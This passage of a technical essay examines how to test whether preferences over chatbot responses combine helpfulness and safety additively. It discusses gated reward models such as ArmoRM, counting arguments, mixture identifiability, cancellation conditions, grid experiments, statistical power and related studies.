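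Pooling can also hide a difference in trade-offs. Suppose every comparison appears equally often under both prompts, and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with these totals. The average of two logistic probabilities is above one half exactly when the two score differences add up to more than zero. The pooled majority therefore follows weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and passes every cancellation condition. In the pooled data, one point of safety appears to be worth one point of helpfulness, but it is worth four points on the chemicals question and a quarter of a point on the short story.

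Even a single prompt can be too broad to count as one context if its raters make different trade-offs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous choices from different types of people don't reveal the average of their rewards. A model trained directly on the pooled choices instead ranks responses by Borda count, or how often each one beats the alternatives. Its ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses are in the dataset.

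### Contexts that are too narrow

At the other extreme, every prompt could be its own context. Double cancellation involves three comparisons, so a prompt with only one or two can't violate it. With many attributes, even a fairly large number of comparisons may not rule anything out.

For comparison $j$, let $d_j$ be the list of differences between the chosen and the rejected response on $k$ attributes. A set of weights $w$ fits the choice if $w \cdot d_j > 0$. Suppose there are $m \le k$ comparisons and their difference lists are linearly independent. The $m$ equations

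$$w \cdot d_1 = 1, \;\dots,\; w \cdot d_m = 1$$

then have a solution, because there are at least as many weights as equations. If a rater had made any of the choices differently, the corresponding $d_j$ would change sign and the equations would still have a solution. Some linear weighting therefore fits every possible pattern of choices, as long as the weights can be negative.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof of the general result. If the difference lists are in general position, meaning that any $k$ or fewer of them are linearly independent, the number of patterns that some weighting fits is

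$$C(m,k) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{m-1}{i}.$$

With ArmoRM's 19 attributes, the formula gives:

| Comparisons in one context | Share of the possible patterns that some weighting fits |
|---|---|
| 19 | 100% |
| 20 | all but 2 of 1,048,576 |
| 38 | 50% |
| 57 | about 0.5% |

Rankings are just as easy to fit with a weighted average of attributes. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, imagines an art judge who ranks paintings by such an average. With $d$ numerical attributes, the judge can produce any ranking of up to $d+1$ paintings in general position. Weighting 19 attribute scores can therefore reproduce any ranking of 20 responses and, by Cover's formula, about 90% of the possible rankings of 21.

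Ordinary datasets are far below these numbers. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, so it has one comparison for each. Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM's gate on data that include about 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback has about 240,000 rated responses, four per prompt, so this is between five and six pairs per prompt. The same calculation for HelpSteer gives about four.

The six possible pairs among four responses are not in general position, because the difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. No weighting could therefore fit a cycle in the choices. But UltraFeedback's pairs come from comparing numerical ratings, which can't produce a cycle. On a typical UltraFeedback prompt, some weighting of 19 scores would fit whatever the ratings were.

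### What non-negative weights rule out

ArmoRM's gate can't output negative weights, so a few choices on a single prompt can refute it. One choice is enough if the winner is no better than its rival on any attribute. Two choices can also conflict, for example if one winner scores 1 point higher than its rival on helpfulness and 2 lower on safety, and another scores 1 point higher on safety and 2 lower on helpfulness. The first choice requires helpfulness to have more than twice the weight of safety, and the second requires safety to have more than twice the weight of helpfulness. Curved value functions might still fit both choices if the choices involve different attribute levels, so this conflict doesn't necessarily refute additivity.

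Such failures would be rare if the attributes were unrelated. Requiring non-negative weights has the same effect as adding 19 comparisons, each won by a response that is better on just one attribute. If scores were unrelated and choices completely random, the counting formula would therefore give a 99.7% chance that some non-negative weighting fits six comparisons in general position, and a 50% chance that one fits 19.

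Random choices would fail more often with ArmoRM's scores, because they are correlated. But when a response wins despite scoring lower on every attribute, that is evidence against any rule that rewards higher scores, additive or not. Such a win is probably due to a careless rater or a wrong attribute score.

In ordinary data, a gated model must therefore be testable mainly because its gate treats similar prompts alike, so that choices on one prompt constrain the weights on others. Statisticians use the same idea for home advantage in sport, one of the extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that Fang and colleagues describe. Match results can contradict a model with a single home advantage for all matches, but a model with a separate one for every match could fit any results.

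The gate's architecture alone doesn't enforce much sharing across prompts. The gate has about 6.3 million parameters but only about a million training pairs, so its fit to those pairs is weak evidence. Its predictions on new prompts are much better evidence, but a wrong prediction could mean that the gate chose the wrong weights for the prompt, that the attribute scores are wrong, or that people don't judge additively on that prompt.

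### Recovering hidden contexts from answers

If nobody knows which contexts exist, people's answers might reveal them. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is possible in an idealised case. Two people have different additive preferences, and an interviewer wants to learn both. Each question is a matching task. For example, given a car that costs €30,000 and has a range of 200 km, both people state the price at which a car with a range of 400 km would be equally good. The interviewer hears €34,000 and €43,000 but doesn't learn who gave which answer.

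Each question leaves two ways to assign the answers, so $n$ questions could leave $2^n$ combinations. The procedure avoids this by asking about each new stretch of an attribute's scale in two ways. Both sets of answers give equations for the slopes of the two value functions on that stretch, and in general only one assignment satisfies all the equations. The interviewer can then work out who gave which answer before moving on, so a finite number of questions is enough.

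The proof assumes exactly two people, who both answer every question without error. Their value functions must consist of straight segments, and the interviewer must know where the segments meet. Auriau and colleagues leave open the cases of more than two people and of value functions with other shapes. Preference datasets, by contrast, contain single noisy choices instead of exact ties, but they have the advantage of recording the prompt for every choice.

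One step of the procedure also fails under common attribute spacing, the assumption behind ArmoRM's gate. To add a third attribute, the interviewer measures it against two intervals of the first, and the relative value of those intervals must differ between the two people. But that relative value is the same for both, because they differ only in their weights.

Suppose a point of safety is worth 4 points of helpfulness to one person and 0.25 to the other, and a point of correctness is worth 2 to one and 0.5 to the other. The interviewer doesn't know whether the person who cares more about safety also cares more about correctness. Asking both people to trade safety directly against correctness would settle it. If the same person cares more about both, a point of safety is worth 2 points of correctness to that person and 0.5 to the other. If not, the answers are 8 and 0.125.

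### Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models

The usual approach to noisy choices is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, such as MiCRo, with separate scores for each hidden group. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves that mixtures of two or more groups are not identifiable from pairwise choices. Different mixtures can predict the same choice probabilities, so even unlimited data may not reveal the groups.

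For example, responses at (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) score 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6 with the chemicals weights and 2.6, 2.0 and 1.4 with the short story weights. In an even mixture, these opposite differences cancel, and each response wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. A single group of people who find all three equally good would produce the same data.

Exactly opposite groups are a special case. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that two groups are generically identifiable if there are at least five responses. This means that exact choice probabilities for all pairs determine the groups' scores and sizes, except for parameter values that would almost never arise at random.

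Four responses are too few because they leave more unknowns than pairs of responses. Each group has $n-1$ free scores for $n$ responses, because its zero is arbitrary, and the size of one group is another unknown. With two groups, four responses therefore give seven unknowns but only six pairs, while five give nine unknowns and ten pairs. UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt would be too few even if thousands of people had judged every pair. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't cover three or more groups.

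Full rankings provide more information than separate choices because each ranking comes from one group, while two separate choices may come from different groups. Zhao and Xia prove that rankings of four responses determine a mixture of two Plackett-Luce models. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) shows that full rankings can't identify $k$ groups with $2k-1$ or fewer responses, so three responses are too few for two groups and five are too few for three.

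Asking the same rater twice also helps separate lasting differences between raters from noise. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices can't separate the two. If people split evenly between A and B, half of them may always prefer A and the other half B, or everyone may be choosing at random. Two different raters disagree half the time in both cases, but one rater who judges the pair twice never switches in the first case and switches half the time in the second. In general, the rate at which two raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater switches measures the lasting differences.

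The same calculation works with prompts in place of raters. An experimenter can take several prompts thought to form one context and write responses to each with the same attribute levels. If two choices from different prompts disagree more often than two from the same prompt, the context probably mixes different trade-offs, provided that the levels mean the same thing on every prompt.

Repeated choices can't distinguish noise from a lack of preference, because a rater who finds two responses equally good but has to choose may also switch between them at random. Saravanan and colleagues show that offering a "no preference" option identifies those cases. This is especially useful for conjoint measurement, which relies on ties.

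### Fixed groups, learned clusters and gates

Developers can fix contexts in advance by topic, for example by treating all medical prompts as one context. A violation then counts as evidence, but it could mean that people don't judge medical answers additively or that the group is too broad, because it includes questions about both drug doses and stretching exercises.

Splitting the group after seeing the violation doesn't resolve this. Moving any one of the three choices in the pooling example to a separate context would remove the violation, even if all three came from a single context in which people don't judge additively.

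The problem is worst when each prompt has only one comparison. If a developer can assign prompts to clusters after seeing the choices, two clusters are enough to fit any such dataset. For almost any weighting $w$, the developer can put a prompt in the first cluster if $w$ scores the chosen response higher and in the second if it scores the rejected response higher. Then $w$ fits every choice in the first cluster, and $-w$ fits every choice in the second.

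With non-negative weights, 19 clusters are enough to explain every preference except those where the chosen response is no better on any attribute. Each cluster puts nearly all its weight on a different attribute, and each prompt goes to a cluster whose main attribute favours the chosen response.

Learned clusters are safer when the choices under test aren't used to assign prompts to them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that infer hidden types of preference while training a separate chatbot policy for each type. A similar method could group prompts using one set of choices, then assign new prompts to clusters from their text alone. A cluster with 1,000 new comparisons and only 19 weights could easily fail the test. But a developer who keeps adding clusters until the violations disappear needs another set of choices to test the result.

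With a continuous gate, hardly any two prompts have exactly the same weights, so each prompt is strictly its own context. We can still use the gate to group prompts into approximate contexts. Suppose the gate's safety weight is between 3.5 and 4.5 times its helpfulness weight for every prompt in a group about chemicals. The gated model then picks the same winner on every prompt in the group, unless one response's advantage in helpfulness is between 3.5 and 4.5 times its disadvantage in safety. An experimenter could leave out those close comparisons and test additivity on the rest as if the weights were constant.

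These groups depend on the gate, because two equally accurate gates with different weights could sort the same prompts into different contexts. Grouping prompts by how the gated model ranks a common set of attribute levels would make the groups less arbitrary, because prompts whose weights produce the same rankings would fall into the same context.

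## How to test additivity within a context

If a gated model's gate reads only the prompt, the total scores for responses to one prompt always satisfy the cancellation conditions, even with random weights, because each total is a weighted sum. A developer therefore can't test such a model by scoring thousands of responses to one prompt and checking whether the totals satisfy those conditions.

The test is uninformative because the same model supplies both the attribute levels and the ranking. Psychometricians have had a similar dispute about the Rasch model, which is also additive. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) accepts that fitting the model doesn't automatically produce a conjoint representation, but maintains that it could in principle.

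### Levels from outside the model

A test of additivity can fail only if the attribute levels come from a source other than the rankings. An experimenter can set the levels by editing responses, or can have raters judge helpfulness and safety separately. People or a reward model then rank the same responses.

The test measures human preferences if people do the ranking, but if a reward model does it, the test measures how the edits change the model's scores. Even ArmoRM could fail the test in that case. Its heads score the whole text, so adding a warning might raise the safety score and also lower the helpfulness score by an amount that depends on how detailed the answer was. The total would still be additive in the model's own scores, but not in the levels the experimenter set.

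A third option is to use the heads' scores as levels and people's choices as the ranking. This test can fail too, but a failure might only mean that the heads scored some responses wrongly.

How an experimenter measures the levels can change the conclusion. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examines how 1,500 participants' stated priorities relate to the AI responses they reward, using 30,049 rated responses. The average coefficient for that relationship was 0.00, 0.33 or 0.85, depending on which of three representations of the attributes the analysis used. An experimenter would be wise to repeat a test of additivity with a second measure of helpfulness and safety.

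### Building the grid

The experimenter chooses a context before seeing any preferences, then writes one response for each combination of three levels of helpfulness and three of safety. For a question about unblocking a drain, the least helpful answers might give only general advice and the most helpful ones exact steps. The least safe answers might recommend a dangerous mixture of chemicals. The nine responses have to include unnatural combinations, such as exact steps with dangerous advice.

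A language model can do much of the rewriting. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses prompts that ask for a large improvement in one attribute and no change to anything else. Such instructions don't always work. In *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues had GPT-4o edit a film review full of typos so that it no longer began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When they had GPT-4o restore the initial vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the first rewrite with the original would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero.

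The equivalent precaution in a grid is to rewrite every response the same number of times, including those that already have the desired levels. Corrected typos and smoother prose should then affect all nine responses about equally.

Next, the experimenter checks that each edit changed only its own attribute. One way is to follow *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of language models as judges, which elicits judgments of 87 attributes, each in a separate call, and presents each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first position isn't mistaken for a difference in quality. Human raters could follow the same procedure. The three responses at one level of helpfulness should be equally helpful whatever their safety, and the three at one level of safety should be equally safe whatever their helpfulness. If they aren't, an apparent violation of additivity may only mean that some responses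 weren't at their intended levels.

The levels of safety and helpfulness should also overlap enough that each is the worse quality in some responses. Otherwise, raters who give extra weight to the worse quality (configural weighting) would look additive.

Finally, raters compare the responses in pairs, more than once and in both orders. Using several texts for each combination of levels reduces the risk that raters remember earlier answers or react to one odd phrase. Each rater should see the whole grid, because the majority preference across raters can violate conditions that every individual rater satisfies.

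### A worked example

Suppose helpfulness has levels 1, 4 and 6 and safety has levels 2, 6 and 10, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The raters use configural weighting, with a weight of 0.7 on the worse quality and 0.3 on the better one. The experimenter sees only their choices, but these are the values behind them:

| | Safety 2 | Safety 6 | Safety 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 1 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
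| Helpfulness 4 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Helpfulness 6 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

The values rise along every row and down every column, so single cancellation holds. The nine responses form 36 pairs, and in 27 of them one response is at least as good as the other on both attributes. The other nine pairs involve a trade-off. Only three of those matter for double cancellation:

| Preferred (helpfulness, safety) | Rejected | Implication if preferences are additive |
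|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | (1, 6) | Helpfulness from 1 to 4 is worth more than safety from 2 to 6 |
| (6, 6) | (4, 10) | Helpfulness from 4 to 6 is worth more than safety from 6 to 10 |
| (1, 10) | (6, 2) | Safety from 2 to 10 is worth more than helpfulness from 1 to 6 |

Together, the first two rows imply that the full range of helpfulness is worth more than the full range of safety. The third row implies the opposite, so no value functions can reproduce these choices.

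Three comparisons have eight possible combinations of outcomes, and only this one and its mirror image violate double cancellation. If the safety levels had been 6, 8 and 10, the same raters would have passed the test, because helpfulness would never have been the higher of the two scores.

There are 36 ways to assign the levels of a 3×3 grid to the letters in the double cancellation formula. Once single cancellation holds, most of the resulting conditions are trivially true and the rest either all hold or all fail, so reporting 36 passes would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Michell (1988), in *Some problems in testing the double cancellation condition in conjoint measurement*, discusses difficulties of this kind.

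### Why small grids are weak tests

Mallows and Vanderbei (2015), in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, studied a mathematical question equivalent to how easily a non-additive rule could pass an additivity test by luck. They used linear programming to find which rankings a sum can produce, among all rankings without ties in which higher levels are always better.

The program looks for a value for each level of each attribute, such that every response in the ranking scores higher than the one below it by at least some amount $\varepsilon$. It makes $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If the best $\varepsilon$ is positive, the ranking is additive, and otherwise it isn't. This checks all the cancellation conditions at once. These are Mallows and Vanderbei's counts:

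| Grid | Possible rankings | Additive | Violate double cancellation | Violate only higher conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 42 | 36 (86%) | 6 | 0 |
| 3×4 | 462 | 295 (64%) | 159 | 8 |
| 3×5 | 6,006 | 2,583 (43%) | 3,233 | 190 |
| 4×4 | 24,024 | 6,660 (28%) | 16,432 | 932 |
| 3×6 | 87,516 | 23,580 (27%) | 60,784 | 3,152 |

Of the 42 rankings, 36 pass the 3×3 test, so one drawn at random would pass 86% of the time. If all 42 were equally likely beforehand, a pass would multiply the odds of additivity by only 42/36, or about 1.17, compared with about 3.6 for a pass on a 4×4 grid. Araujo, Black and colleagues (2023) prove in *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux* that the share of rankings that are additive tends to zero as grids grow, provided that each attribute has at least three levels.

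Mallows and Vanderbei also prove that every such ranking is additive when one attribute has only two levels. A study that makes safety a yes-or-no attribute therefore cannot find a violation of double cancellation.

Real preferences are not random rankings, though. A rule that departs only slightly from additivity will usually produce a ranking that an additive rule could also produce, so even a 4×4 grid is a weaker test against realistic non-additive rules than the 28% suggests.

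The last column of the table counts rankings that pass double cancellation but fail a more complicated condition. For example, let $h_0, h_1, h_2$ be levels of helpfulness and $s_0, \dots, s_3$ levels of safety, and suppose that a rater makes these four choices:

$$(h_1,s_0) \succ (h_0,s_1), \quad (h_2,s_2) \succ (h_1,s_3), \quad (h_0,s_3) \succ (h_1,s_2), \quad (h_1,s_1) \succ (h_2,s_0).$$

Every level appears as often among the winners as among the losers. If the preferences were additive, the winners' total score would have to exceed the losers', but the two totals are equal because they contain the same terms. Araujo and colleagues state the general rule that no additive representation exists if two separate, equally large sets of responses contain each level equally often and each response in one set beats its partner in the other.

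Triple cancellation is another condition to check on a 4×4 grid. In the form that *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets* uses, it compares two safety steps. If one pair of helpfulness levels shows that the second step is worth no more than the first, any gain in helpfulness that makes up for the first must also make up for the second. Configural weighting can violate this when one step falls in a region where safety is the worse quality and the other in a region where helpfulness is.

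About 95% of the non-additive 4×4 rankings already fail double cancellation. The main benefit of a 4×4 grid is that it contains 16 different 3×3 grids to test, although these overlap, so the 16 tests aren't independent.

### Noise and the number of judgments

Raters are inconsistent, so the experimenter observes choice frequencies instead of a ranking. Suppose choices in the worked example follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the values in the first table as scores. The last column of the table below gives the number of independent judgments needed for an 80% chance of finding a majority that differs significantly from 50% at the 5% level.

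| Comparison | Gap in scores | Share choosing the winner | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) over (1, 6) | 0.1 | 52.5% | about 3,100 |
| (6, 6) over (4, 10) | 0.2 | 55.0% | about 790 |
| (1, 10) over (6, 2) | 0.5 | 62.2% | about 130 |

Even with about 4,000 judgments in total, each of the three majorities has an 80% chance of being significant, so the chance that all three are significant is only about one half.

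If we assume the Bradley-Terry model, we can test additivity with far fewer judgments. Under additivity, the three gaps, measured in the directions given in the table, must sum to zero because every term cancels. Here they sum to 0.8. The experimenter can estimate each gap from the log odds and test whether the sum differs from zero. An 80% chance of detecting the violation requires about 150 judgments per comparison, or 450 in total. If the model's curve is wrong, however, the test could show a false violation or miss a real one, a risk that the test of majorities avoids.

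Choosing the levels well also increases power. If the experimenter uses pilot data to choose levels at which the first two comparisons are close to ties, additivity requires the third to be close to a tie too, so any departure from additivity appears entirely in that comparison. The experimenter should find the ties from choices that split evenly, since asking people to fill in a matching value can change the trade-off.

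Noise also produces false alarms. If all three comparisons are exact ties, the observed majorities will form one of the two forbidden patterns a quarter of the time. The measurement theorists Krantz and Wallsten, quoted in *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology*, call both false alarms and misses due to low power statistically inevitable. A raw count of violations is therefore weak evidence about whether additivity holds.

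Order-constrained methods estimate the choice probabilities twice, once freely and once subject to the inequalities that the cancellation conditions require. If the constrained estimates fit much worse, the data are evidence against additivity. *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2018) reviews computational methods for the Bayesian version of this approach.

Psychometricians developed several of these tests for exam data. *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) improves a Bayesian method that imposes the order restrictions while estimating the probability of a correct answer, and applies it to a reading test. Domingue's software, *ConjointChecks* (2024), tests single and double cancellation in yes-or-no data with measurement error. An experimenter could use it here by asking raters whether each response in the grid is acceptable.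 *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2017) presents one test for the whole hierarchy of cancellation conditions, which would suit a 4×4 grid better.

*Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* reports simulations of how well these checks work. They often missed the simulated violations with a sample of 250 but worked quite consistently with 1,000. The checks produce a violation rate with no obvious threshold for success, so the paper compares it with the rate in simulated additive data. For a response grid, the experimenter would fit the best additive model, generate many artificial datasets from it and check whether the real data contain more violations than the artificial data.

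### Repeating the grid in a second context

Passing the test in one context is evidence of additivity there, but not that attribute levels are spaced the same way in other contexts. To test for common spacing, the experimenter writes the same grid for a second context, such as maths problems, and checks whether the helpfulness steps stay in the same order by size.

Two comparisons in each context can be enough. Take one safety step, from $s_0$ to $s_1$, and suppose that raters make these choices:

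| Context | First choice | Second choice | Larger helpfulness step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | $(h_1,s_0) \succ (h_0,s_1)$ | $(h_1,s_1) \succ (h_2,s_0)$ | from $h_0$ to $h_1$ |
| Maths problem | $(h_0,s_1) \succ (h_1,s_0)$ | $(h_2,s_0) \succ (h_1,s_1)$ | from $h_1$ to $h_2$ |

On the chemicals question, the safety step is worth less than the first helpfulness step and more than the second. On the maths problem, it is worth more than the first and less than the second, so the order of the two helpfulness steps reverses. A positive weight can't change which helpfulness step is larger, so no gate over a common scale fits all four choices.

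A failure could also mean that $h_1$ is not the same level of helpfulness in both contexts. The separate ratings therefore have to be comparable across prompts as well as within them, perhaps by using example responses that define each level. Raters may find it hard to match levels between subjects as different as chemistry and maths.

Even if the order of the steps stays the same, their sizes may differ. Detecting a difference in size requires finer safety steps or the exact ties from the condition for common spacing.

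### Comparing models on held-out choices

An experimenter can also fit increasingly flexible models to some of the choices and measure how well each predicts the rest. The table gives the number of free parameters for two attributes with four levels each in ten contexts. The weights don't have to sum to 1, so the models can represent differences in how decisively people choose.

| Model | Score in context $c$ | Free parameters |
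|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | $\sum_i w_i\,a_i$ | 2 |
| Fixed curves | $\sum_i u_i(a_i)$ | 6 |
| Weights by context, given scores | $\sum_i w_i(c)\,a_i$ | 20 |
| Weights by context, common curves | $\sum_i w_i(c)\,u_i(a_i)$ | 24 |
| Separate curves for each context | $\sum_i u_i^c(a_i)$ | 60 |
| Interactions within each context | $F^c(a_1,a_2)$ | 150 |

If fixed curves predict better than fixed weights, the steps between the given scores differ in value. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It compares theories of how people choose between options with numerical features. The winning theory applies a concave curve to each feature before weighting it, so an extreme advantage on one feature counts for less than several moderate ones.

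Context-dependent weights may predict better than fixed weights only because they make up for a missing curve, so that improvement alone would not prove that trade-offs change with the context. The trade-offs do change if context-dependent weights on common curves predict better than fixed curves. Comparing context-dependent weights on common curves with context-dependent weights on the given scores shows whether a gate like ArmoRM's would benefit from better scales.

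If separate curves improve the predictions further, the attributes don't have common spacing. If adding interactions then improves the predictions again, the scores that best explain the choices are not additive within a context.

Interactions can improve predictions of how often people choose each response even when an additive model could reproduce their ranking. This would happen if people multiplied positive values of helpfulness and safety. Only a violation of cancellation would show that the ranking itself isn't additive.

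The held-out choices should include combinations of levels that are missing from the training data, because models that fit ordinary responses equally well may disagree only about unusual ones. Average accuracy can also hide differences between models. A 4×4 grid has 120 pairs, but only 36 involve a trade-off. In the other 84, one response is at least as good on both attributes, so any sensible model predicts the winner.

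### Interactions in conjoint surveys

Social scientists often run experiments that resemble this protocol. In a conjoint survey, people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes the researcher sets at random. The usual analysis estimates how much each attribute changes the chance that people choose a profile, averaged over the other attributes.

Averages can hide interactions. If a trait helps a candidate in half of the combinations with other traits and hurts equally in the other half, its average effect is zero. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, therefore test whether an attribute matters in any way. They keep people's choices fixed, redraw the attribute many times using the survey's randomisation rule, and recompute a measure of its influence each time, often with a machine learning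 model. If the attribute has no influence, the measure from the real data should be similar to those from the redrawn data.

They applied the test to two earlier surveys. In one, 1,396 Americans each judged five pairs of hypothetical immigrants described by nine attributes. The average effects had shown little difference between immigrants from Mexico and from Europe, but the new test found that respondents treated them differently. In the other, 1,583 people made ten choices each between candidates with 13 attributes. The candidate's gender had no clear average effect in congressional elections, but the new test found that it mattered.

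These results don't directly refute additivity, because the test would also detect an attribute whose effect is purely additive. When the average effect is near zero, a positive result suggests that the effect varies, but it may vary between respondents rather than between combinations of attributes. Ham and colleagues' related tests for profile order effects, carryover from earlier questions and fatigue would be useful in a study of chatbot responses, where raters have much more to read.

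*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) checks additivity more directly, in a three-attribute conjoint survey about AI regulation. Safety objectives and government authority had a modest positive interaction in one model (p = 0.03), while the three-way interaction was not significant. The two-way interaction was small compared with the attributes' separate effects, so an additive model approximated these average preferences reasonably well.

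Attributes can interact in their effect on choice probabilities even when cancellation holds. In the Bradley-Terry model, a helpfulness advantage that adds 1 to a response's score raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73% if the responses are otherwise equal. If the response is already ahead by 2 on safety, the same advantage raises its chance only from 88% to 95%. The effect of helpfulness seems to depend on safety, although the scores are additive.

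Detecting interactions also takes a lot of data. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) cites an analysis of 15 highly cited conjoint experiments in which the median effect was 5 percentage points. For an attribute with two levels, detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes about 3,100 independent profiles. Detecting an interaction half as large takes about 50,000, because the effect is smaller and the estimate compares four smaller groups.

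### Axiom tests on language models

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested whether 12 language models meet six conditions for consistent choice. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The portfolios came from a grid of 17 returns and 10 levels of risk. Each model saw each pair in both orders, and Buchanan and Foster averaged the results to remove any preference for the first or second option.

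All 12 models consistently preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Between 86% and 100% of the tested chains of three portfolios were transitive. The models did much worse when the options included a third, clearly inferior portfolio. Its presence should not affect the relative odds of choosing the original two, but on an index where 1 means no effect, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92.

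None of the six tests is a cancellation test, but the grid would allow one, since it contains 81,600 different 3×3 subgrids. For the seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster could read the log-odds of each choice directly, without sampling noise. Three comparisons, each made in both orders, would then show whether double cancellation holds in any 3×3 subgrid that satisfies single cancellation.

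Their analysis does contain indirect evidence on additivity. They fitted each model's choices with the value

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2) = (\mu - \beta\mu^2) - \beta\sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\beta$ the aversion to risk. This is a sum of one function of return and one function of risk. It explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in log-odds for the seven models. An additive rule is evidently a good approximation here, although the remaining variation could still contain systematic violations.

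*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also tests language models for consistency, using four axioms of expected utility theory. Those axioms concern lotteries, so a model could satisfy them without adding up the attributes of an outcome. Neither study tests a reward model that scores written responses.

### Controlled edits of responses

Studies that edit responses and measure the change in reward come closer to the full protocol. Reber and colleagues developed double rewriting to estimate the effect of attributes such as length, complexity and helpfulness on several leading reward models. For these three, the estimated effects were much smaller than a simple comparison of responses with and without the attribute suggested. They also found that when GPT-4o changed the sentiment of responses and then changed it back, ArmoRM's rewards didn't return to their original distribution, which confirms that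 the rewrites had altered something else.

Reber and colleagues' method changes one attribute at a time, between two levels. Crossing two such attributes would give only 2×2 grids, which are too small to violate double cancellation. To prove that double rewriting works, they also assume that unintended changes add a separate term to the reward. If correcting a typo were worth more in a safe answer than in an unsafe one, that difference could bias the estimated effect of safety. They present the assumption as sufficient for their proof, not as a fact about reward models, and a test of additivity should check it before relying on it.

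They also estimated the effect of removing an attribute from responses that had it and of adding it to responses that didn't. The two effects can differ substantially, which could be a sign of interactions, since the two groups of responses differ in other ways. The gap could also come from differences between prompts, because a gated model weights attributes differently across prompts even if it is additive on each one.

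Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) added human judgments in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used double rewriting to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness in responses to 100 queries per feature, and three people judged each pair. The models they tested, including four reward models and three language models acting as judges, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with it in more than 50% of cases for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% for list formatting.

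With this much disagreement, a reward model could pass a cancellation test that people fail, or the reverse, so each needs its own test. Bharadwaj and colleagues also varied one feature at a time. They collected three judgments per pair, which is enough for an average over 100 queries but far too few to establish a ranking on any single query.

Nobody seems to have published the full test, in which people or a reward model rank a crossed grid of responses and the researcher checks whether the rankings satisfy double and higher cancellation, first in one context and then in another. The texts would be cheap to produce, since Reber and colleagues spent roughly $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice. Nearly all the cost of a human study would come from collecting thousands of careful judgments.
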